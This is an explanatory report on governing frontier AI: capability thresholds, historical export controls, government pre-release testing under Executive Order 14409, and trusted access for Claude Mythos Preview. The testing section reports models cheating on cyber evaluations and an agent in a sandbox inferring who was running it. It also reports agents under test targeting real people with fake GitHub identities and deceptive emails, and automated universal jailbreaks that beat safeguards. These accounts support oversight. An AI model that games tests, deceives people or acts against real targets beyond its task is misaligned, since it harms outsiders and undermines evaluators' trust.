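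The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, including advances such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the aim. It should fall as training gets cheaper if the aim is to cover models that can help someone build a weapon, but rise as developers train bigger models if the aim is to cover the most advanced ones. The Act defines its target by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests raising the threshold, even though a model that could help a novice grow a virus in 2026 will be just as helpful in 2028, however many better models have appeared by then.

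Lowering the threshold over time soon causes problems too. If it fell sixfold each year, it would drop from 10²⁶ to 10²³ operations in under four years. The Commission associates 10²³ operations with models of about one billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. A rule that used compute alone and kept lowering the threshold to match the danger would cover many small firms and university groups.

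OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike compute, it reflects improvements in algorithms and data. But it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which can change a model greatly. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's example of three versions of Claude Sonnet that had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Kaplan also warns that limits on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

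### Measured capability

Basing the rules on what a model can do would be more direct. Drafters then have to describe the dangerous ability in advance, choose a test as a proxy for it, and set the score at which the rule begins to apply. They also have to specify the test conditions, such as which tools the model may use and whether its safeguards are on.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of an uplift trial in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack. Such trials are slow; the one by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, long enough for developers to release several new frontier models. In practice, a regulator would have to rely mostly on quicker tests and run occasional trials to check that those tests are still predictive.

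The threshold score is hard to justify. Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same size. A rise from 60% to 70% on a benchmark might be trivial, or it might be enough for an attack to start working. Drafters can partly avoid the problem by tying the threshold to one concrete result, such as taking over a standard test network without human help, rather than to a general index.

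Few people outside the developers can check the results. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Public bodies may be able to see more if they have the staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's power to demand access to frontier models took effect in August 2026, with an evaluation unit of 36 people.

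A developer that wants its model to score low can give it few attempts or poor tools during testing. An honest developer can also get a misleading result. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, notes that some models keep improving as they use more compute on a task, well beyond the amount used per task in training. Officials may therefore learn little from a test with a budget of $100 per task about what a foreign intelligence service could do with $100,000. Developers of harmless models bear the needless burden of paying for tests to find out that the rule does not apply to them.

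The EU lets the Commission designate models case by case instead of relying on a single score. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The Commission presumes that a model has a large effect on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there. Case-by-case designation lets the Commission include a small but dangerous model, but makes it somewhat harder to predict which models the rules will cover.

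### A threshold that developers cannot see

The classified cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409 makes planning difficult. A developer decides on the size of a training run, its security and a launch date months before the model exists, and it can't check those plans or early versions of the model against a secret threshold. A public compute threshold would let the developer see at the planning stage whether it will apply, and a public capability threshold would let it test early versions and adjust.

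Suppose a developer thinks it has an even chance of a 30-day review. It can't plan around the average delay of 15 days, because the launch will slip by either 30 days or none. It must either leave a month free that it may not need or announce a date that it may miss. A cautious company might also train its model less on finding vulnerabilities, and defenders would lose a useful tool. Outsiders also can't tell whether the government treats similar models alike, which was the complaint about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

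Publishing a very precise threshold might show adversaries which attacks worry the government most. Officials could instead publish a general description of the ability, the test conditions and some retired sample tasks, while keeping the current tasks secret. They could also test an early version of a model and tell the developer provisionally whether the rules will cover it. That answer could change, since a model can improve a lot late in training, but the developer would have something to plan around.

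### Company size

Revenue measures a company's ability to bear the cost of a rule, and accountants already check it. New York first defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. It then switched to California's test, which is revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a large group cannot avoid the rules by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

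The change matters for young companies. A start-up that has raised $1 billion from investors, spent $300 million training frontier models and earned $50 million from customers would be a large developer under New York's first definition but not under the second, though its models would be just as dangerous. It would still be a frontier developer if it passed the compute threshold. In California, such companies have to produce a less demanding transparency report, according to the California State Assembly.

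California's legislators accepted, in findings reproduced in ETO's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further laws. A developer's size is a sensible basis for deciding how much paperwork it can manage, but a poor one for deciding whether anyone should test its model at all. A size test alone would also burden a big retailer that trained a modest model to answer customers' questions, which is one reason both states apply the test only above the compute threshold.

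### Intended use

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to their intended use. Its high-risk category includes systems intended as safety components of products, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains, and systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. After a delay agreed in 2026, the rules for these systems will apply from December 2027 and August 2028. A regulator can check the intended use in the product's instructions and marketing, but a seller can sometimes avoid the rules by describing the product more vaguely. A firm with a very simple tool in a listed field may face more work than the risk justifies.

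This test has a basic flaw when applied to misuse. No company that files compliance documents sells a chatbot for writing ransomware to attack hospitals. The harmful purpose is the customer's, and the developer may never learn of it.

California and New York instead put the duties on whoever trains the model. New York's definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that only use, host or build on other people's models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This spares thousands of ordinary businesses, but it also leaves out a cloud company that hosts an open-weight model, even though that company may be the only party able to see a customer misusing it. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

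The four tests work better in sequence than as alternatives. A low compute threshold can exclude the great majority of models with little effort, provided that officials can add a small or distilled model when there is evidence that it poses a risk. Officials can then use capability tests to decide which of the remaining models need safeguards, and company size to decide how much reporting to ask for. Intended use is most helpful as a test for businesses that deploy a model in a sensitive setting. All four tests will need revising, and revision came late in two earlier attempts to control software.

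### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. Under a 1992 arrangement with the software industry, companies could readily export products with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. Americans could buy products with much stronger encryption, so Netscape made one version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

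In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted by the export version in eight days, mostly using the spare time of about 120 workstations. Late the next year the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list. It offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain users' keys. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

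The government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products at the end of 1998. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time review. But in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted "export-grade" encryption from the 1990s, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it.

The software industry had helped negotiate the 40-bit limit, but the limit stayed the same for years while computers got faster and foreign firms sold stronger products. Consulting the people who build a technology was therefore not enough by itself. Drafters of an AI threshold would do well to agree at the outset when they will revisit it and what evidence would lead them to change it.

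AI differs from encryption in important ways. Encryption mainly protects its user, so its spread made most people safer, even though it also helped some criminals. A model that can find and exploit vulnerabilities is useful for attack as well as defence. AI also has no equivalent of key length, which was a good measure of how long a brute-force search would take. Training a frontier model takes a lot of money and equipment, whereas anyone could write strong encryption from published mathematics. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, however, they are about as hard to recall as an encryption program.

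### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their list of controlled goods. Companies had been selling spyware to repressive governments, which used it against journalists and dissidents. The entry defined intrusion software, roughly, as software that evades a computer's monitoring or defences to take data or run outside instructions. The controls applied to the systems that create, deliver or operate such software, and to the technology for developing it.

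But this also describes much ordinary computer security work. A researcher who finds a vulnerability often writes a short program to prove it is real, then sends the details to the software's maker, who may be in another country. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, security companies and researchers objected that they might need a licence to report a flaw or even discuss one with a foreign colleague. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. The same year, HP pulled out of a hacking competition in Tokyo because of legal uncertainty over Japan's version.

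The US government held back its rule and returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate, with security experts now helping its delegation. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or responding to cyber incidents, and narrowed the software controls to tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

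The drafters had a reasonable target, but they defined it by how the software worked, which was the one thing spyware and defensive tools had in common. People who worked with such tools every day saw the problem quickly once they read the text. The mistake was slow to fix because Wassenaar decides by consensus, so one member can block a change. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that other members have accused Russia of doing so in recent years. An international agreement on AI should therefore leave technical thresholds to a body that can change them without unanimous consent.

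This case is closer to AI, especially to models with cyber skills, but the 2017 remedy does not suit AI well. An exemption for vulnerability disclosure works because each report has a specific purpose, whereas a model has many. However, a developer that hosts its own model can cut off customers who misuse it, which the seller of a hacking tool often cannot do.

Thousands of small firms and independent researchers make security tools, and many of those who objected in 2015 had no product to protect. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and all of them have a financial stake in which models the rules cover. Drafters need these companies' technical knowledge, but they should also show the text to defenders, academics and outside testers before it is final, as NIST did when it invited public comment on its AI 800-1 guidance.

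## Testing models before release

Developers test how dangerous their own models are, but they have a financial interest in the results and rarely know what governments know about attackers. British and American testing bodies have therefore examined some frontier models before release, with the developers' permission. In 2026 governments and developers argued over whether testing should remain optional, who should do it, and what should happen when a test finds a serious danger.

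### How a capability test works

Testers begin with a threat model, a description of who might misuse the AI, what they want, what resources they have and where they would get stuck without help. For example, testers might consider a criminal gang that has stolen an employee's password and wants to take over the company's network. The gang can pay for computing time, but nobody in it knows how to get from one machine to the next. The test should measure whether the AI can supply that skill.

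Testers then build a task that needs the same skill. In cyber security, the simplest kind is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. These challenges are cheap to run and easy to mark, but each covers only a narrow skill. A cyber range is more realistic because the model has to carry out a long chain of steps across a simulated network.

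A model's test score is hard to interpret unless the testers know how hard the tasks are for people. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Britain's AISI explains how it measures this for its shorter cyber tasks. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It can then describe a model's ability by how long an expert would need for the tasks the model can complete. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The human baselines are weakest for the hardest tasks, since only six tasks take eight hours or more and few people have tried them.

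Testers also have to decide how much work a model may do, and they usually set the limit in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for each of these tasks so that it can compare models over time, and it accepts that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time for them.

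A thorough evaluation tests the model both with and without its safeguards. Testing without them shows what someone could do after stealing the model or bypassing its safeguards. Testers also try to defeat the safeguards to see what an ordinary customer could get. A model that is dangerous only without safeguards may be safe enough to offer from the developer's own servers, but not to publish for download. If a model is dangerous even with safeguards, the developer needs to strengthen them or restrict who can use it.

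Safeguards that pass a test can later fail against new attacks, even if the model has not changed. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. The method worked against the best-defended systems.

### UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AISI, reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

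AISI also ran the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

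Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If three succeed, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. Even a low success rate is worrying if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten will succeed at least once about 97% of the time. Ten failures in a row are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would produce them about 60% of the time.

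The range was easier to attack than a real company's network in some respects. It had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks once inside, but could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. The test is therefore informative about what the gang with the stolen password could do to a company with poor security, but much less so if the company's security is good.

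AISI later received a newer version of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The earlier version had failed on this range, getting stuck on the ordinary office systems that came before the industrial equipment. Test results for one version of a model may therefore not hold for the version that customers receive.

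Scores can also mislead when models cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A score overstates a model's skill if the model finds a shortcut to the hidden text without carrying out the attack. A model might also behave differently if it recognises a test. In an AISI experiment published in April, an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of a human operator. Testers therefore need to read the records of what agents did as well as count their successes.

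Testing can also cause harm. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper on an incident in late July, when agents under test targeted real people and organisations on the internet. AISI found 19 such actions in 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. None succeeded, and AISI knew of no harm. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The agents had created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safety classifiers. It has since tightened its security, but the incident gives developers a fair reason to ask, before they hand over a model, how a government will contain it.

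### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Before June 2026, American testing relied on agreements between NIST and individual companies. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. CRS notes that these agreements did not provide for publishing information about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. UK AISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026.

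President Trump's June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a process led by security agencies. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set it up. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, but CAISI does not appear in the text. The process has four parts:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials.
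2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect important systems.

The order allows a government review of up to 30 days before the partners receive the model, but it sets no interval between their access and a public launch. A developer that gives partners access a month before the public could begin the review two months before launch.

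The order makes government access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but does not specify the details. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to scrutinise those terms before they opt in. For example, a developer would want to know whether the NSA may keep a vulnerability that the model finds during testing and use it against a foreign network. CRS adds that officials may ask probing questions about a model's design and training data, and that a federal store of such information could attract attackers.

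Section 3 does not specify what happens after a bad result. The government does not have to publish its findings, and the developer does not have to act on them. The process also covers only cyber abilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone grow a virus but was poor at hacking.

The last clause rules out reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit is narrow because section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. The administration has also made Anthropic suspend access to a model, and CRS suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply. Ropes & Gray points out that voluntary practices can become a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect of a company. A developer that skipped a review its rivals had accepted might then find it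 harder to defend itself in court after an attack.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline and went through it with companies three days later. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration had no obligation to broadcast everything unclassified. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

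What outsiders know comes mainly from anonymous people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports these terms:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- Nothing in it restricts open models after their release.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.
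- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
- The government wants versions as close to public release as possible.

The last point makes sense given AISI's experience with the two versions of Mythos Preview. But if the only test comes in the final month, the developer has little time to fix a problem and may already have announced a launch date. An early test followed by a shorter check of the final version would give both sides more time.

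Nolan takes the limits on employees to mean that a developer's own staff would have restricted use of the model during the review. Developers use unreleased models in their research, so losing a month of help from their best one could set them back significantly. The limits would also reduce a risk that many proposals do not address, which is that a dangerous model can cause damage inside a company before any customer has it.

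The exemption for open-weight models is the weakest part of the framework. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework who confirmed the exemption. A developer cannot recall an open model after release, which makes testing it beforehand more valuable. The exemption does spare smaller developers some work, and open models are generally less capable than the best closed ones. But AISI found in July that leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, so an exempt model could soon have the abilities that led officials to review a closed one.

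The US government cannot make Chinese developers submit their models before release, so it can only test them afterward. CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, after its release and found that its cyber abilities trailed those of leading American closed models. This limit does not apply to American open-weight developers, who could volunteer for a review as their closed-source rivals can. Nolan reports that some of them fear being exempted from review, because customers may prefer models that seem to have the government's approval.

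*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of critics from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, but noted that companies that had not been briefed would find it hard to decide whether to join. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

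The test questions have to stay secret, but the confidentiality terms, timetable and application procedure can be public. Small developers need this information to decide whether they can afford to take part, and it would be of almost no use to attackers.

### The NSA sets the standard and applies it

The director of the NSA has the final say on both the threshold and which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch a mistake. A dangerous model will escape review without the public finding out if the threshold is too high, and developers will have trouble showing that they are being put through unnecessary reviews if it is too low. Ropes & Gray adds that the NSA's criteria will not go through the public comment process that is usual for federal standards.

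The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from among the federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on funding from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking the security of cloud services. It accepts that another layer of review would take time and money.

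These assessors would be more independent of developers than of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. They could still catch technical errors, particularly if they reran some of the tests without knowing the NSA's results. But a centre that relies on defence contracts may hesitate to tell an important customer that its threshold is wrong. Reporting disagreements to the congressional intelligence committees as well would make them harder to hide.

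Others want a civilian agency in charge. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to do this, the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that AI oversight should sit "where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA would still have to help, since it knows more than any civilian body about how foreign states attack networks. It could write the secret tasks, while a civilian agency runs them and decides which models are covered.

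### Voluntary access, mandatory evaluation or approval

The June order relies on developers to grant access voluntarily. Such testing needs no new law and can begin as soon as a developer agrees, but a developer that expects a bad result can refuse. CRS says the possible gaps include refusals by major developers, criteria that are too narrow, and reviews that are too short.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the most capable models be required to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. CAISI would assess each model's abilities, safeguards and remaining risk, and could recommend changes. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and explain its response. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation, and if CAISI missed it, the developer could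 release the model without penalty.

Publishing warnings puts some pressure on companies to act on them, because a company that ignored one would have to explain itself to customers, and to a court if the predicted harm occurred. But a full account of a dangerous ability could help attackers, so the public would probably see only a summary, which the company could play down more easily.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says the deadline means the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI has the capacity to run the tests. It also objects that many of the necessary tests do not exist yet and that CAISI would develop them with the companies whose models it is supposed to test. OpenAI wants private assessors to carry out further periodic reviews. The institute replies that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run service might be faster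 and more independent.

OpenAI's deadline prevents an underfunded agency from delaying a model indefinitely by failing to finish its tests. But it also gives the developer a reason to want testing to go slowly. Congress could reduce this incentive by starting the testing period only when the developer has provided full access, and by allowing one short extension if early results are alarming.

Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic proposed a system closer to approval. The institute compares this system to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft, because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Developers could not ignore a bad test result, but a mistaken result would do much more damage.

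Suppose the government tests 36 models a year and two of them are dangerous. Its test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. An approval system based on this test would block an average of 1.8 dangerous models and 1.7 safe ones a year, so nearly half of the models it blocked would be safe. Such a system therefore needs a quick second test and a right of appeal. If the government has no power to block releases, the developer of a safe model that fails can explain the error and release it anyway, but developers can also release dangerous models that fail.

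| | Voluntary access | Mandatory evaluation, no power to block | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Executive Order 14409 | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's proposal |
| Can a developer refuse the test? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the tester stop a release? | No | No | Yes |
| If the tester runs late | The developer can go ahead | The developer can go ahead | The release waits, unless the law sets a time limit |
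| Main danger | Risky developers stay away | Developers ignore the findings or outlast the tester | Errors and political pressure keep safe models off the market |

Mandatory evaluation looks like the best next step while the tests are still this uncertain. It would reach developers that don't currently take part and would show how often the tests are right, which Congress needs to know before it gives anyone the power to block a release. The argument for waiting gets weaker as models become more dangerous, since the first serious miss could cause great harm.

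### How many tests at once?

If six developers each release six models a year, the government has 36 models to test. At 30 days per test, that is 1,080 days of testing a year, so about three tests would be running at once on average.

Three teams would not be enough, however, because releases do not arrive at even intervals. Suppose they arrive at random, each test occupies one team for the full 30 days, and the deadline is also 30 days. A model that arrives when every team is busy will then miss its test. Under OpenAI's proposal the developer could release it anyway. The share of models that miss out is given by a standard formula for telephone lines, where *a* is the average load of 2.96 and *c* is the number of teams:

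*B* = (*aᶜ* / *c*!) ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *aᶜ* / *c*!)

| Test teams | Share of models that go untested |
|---|---|
| 3 | 34% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 6 | 5% |

To test 95% of models on time, the government would need twice as many teams as the average workload requires. Real releases may be more clustered than in this estimate because developers often respond to each other's launches, though a shared calendar would help. If half of the models changed enough to need a second full test, the average number of tests running at once would rise from about three to 4.4.

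CAISSI, as CAISI is now called, is far from having this capacity. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Even if it spent all of that on 36 tests, it would have less than $280,000 for each, including salaries and computing. A legal duty to test every frontier model would have little effect until Congress provided more money, which OpenAI's blueprint asks for first.

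### CAISSI and the White House

A testing agency that is independent of developers can still face political pressure. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried, that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

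Critics worry that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. The accounts rest largely on anonymous sources and do not show that anyone has changed a result, but outsiders would now find it hard to tell if someone had. ABC News reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. CAISSI also has no permanent head. The government hired and fired a director within days in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the director of NIST has been filling in.

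An informal reporting line threatens independence more than a formal one because outsiders cannot see who gave which instruction. The White House needs to learn quickly about a dangerous model, but it can receive results without supervising the people who produce them. If CAISSI published its methods in advance and a summary of every evaluation by a fixed date, officials could still disagree with a finding but would find it harder to hide.

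### American testers first, British testers later

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office, according to a Politico report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic appears to have complied, since it did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. The company said it was working with the US government to give more partners access, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible.

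In May an industry source worried that giving Washington early access would interfere with allied testing, and it now has. The American government has a reasonable claim to go first with a model that could be used to attack its own networks. But the delay keeps out a tester with about eight times CAISI's budget during the weeks when its findings could still change a release. British hospitals and banks face the same attackers and may have to wait longer to prepare. The delay also makes a second opinion less likely, and one is especially useful when the first comes from a classified test.

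Two 30-day reviews in a row would take 60 days, and a developer in a close race would be tempted to skip the British one. If the British and American governments tested at the same time, under a shared agreement on security and disclosure, they could both finish within 30 days. They could also divide the work, with one running the cyber range tests while the other tries to break the model's safeguards. The two countries' institutes have run joint tests before, so the obstacle is mainly political.

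Ropes & Gray warns that a developer outside the United States may raise national security concerns at home if it gives its model to an American signals intelligence agency. A French developer, for example, might accept a test by UK AISI or the EU AI Office but refuse one by the NSA. If governments accepted each other's results, the developer would need only one test, but the governments would first have to agree on common methods and share enough evidence to trust each other's findings.

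## Deciding who may use, download or export a model

Once testers know what a model can do, someone has to decide who gets access to it. The options depend on where the model runs, because a developer can enforce conditions on its own servers but not on a downloaded copy. Governments can also restrict who abroad may use a model, as the United States did with Anthropic for 18 days in June 2026.

### How trusted access works

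Under trusted access, a developer gives a powerful ability first, or only, to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes one such scheme in detail. It is for security professionals whose legitimate work the company's safeguards would otherwise block, and it has five steps:

1. Applicants prove who they are. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number.
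2. Applicants describe their security work and how they will use the model. Firms that break into clients' systems to test them must also provide evidence, such as a professional accreditation.
3. Anthropic grants one of three levels of access and loosens the model's safeguards to match.
4. Anthropic keeps data on how members use the model, so that it can look for misuse.
5. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

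| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

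The levels are useful because most defenders don't need the most dangerous abilities. A hospital's IT staff can check whether a flaw affects their systems without a model that can write an attack exploiting it. Some activities are prohibited at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

Checking applicants does little to prevent misuse if a criminal later steals an approved account. Anthropic therefore requires members to use multi-factor authentication and to replace their API keys, which programs use as passwords, at least every seven days. The two higher levels also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

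Monitoring is the weakest step. Organisations exempt from Anthropic's data rules can use the programme internally without the company retaining any data. A bank may have good reasons to want this, but Anthropic would have much less to examine after an attack. The company is working on a system that would let these customers keep the data in cloud storage they control.

### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a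 line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to go from ordinary user access to complete control of a machine. It found nearly all of these vulnerabilities without human guidance.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners. They were the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received it. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The aim was for a few organisations to protect many people by fixing the software that everyone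 else runs.

Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic benefits from impressive numbers, so the reviews of its scan of over 1,000 open-source projects are more informative. The model rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. If the same share of the rest is confirmed, the scan found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. By then Anthropic had told the maintainers about an estimated 530, and they had patched 75, under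 2% of the expected total.

It was still early, since maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they could not keep up. A restricted release gives defenders time, but how much they can fix in that time depends on how many people are available to write and install patches. Secrecy may also have slowed defenders at first. Anthropic bound partners to confidentiality and later let them share what they found, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

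Access then widened in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview for about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 for a small number of partners, with fewer |
| 12 June | Withdrawal of both new models after a US government order |
| 26 June to 1 July | Return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations, then of Fable 5 to the public |
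| 21 August | Mythos 5 inside Anthropic's own security product, with partners' products to follow |
| 6 October | Three levels of access, with the original programme's members in the highest |

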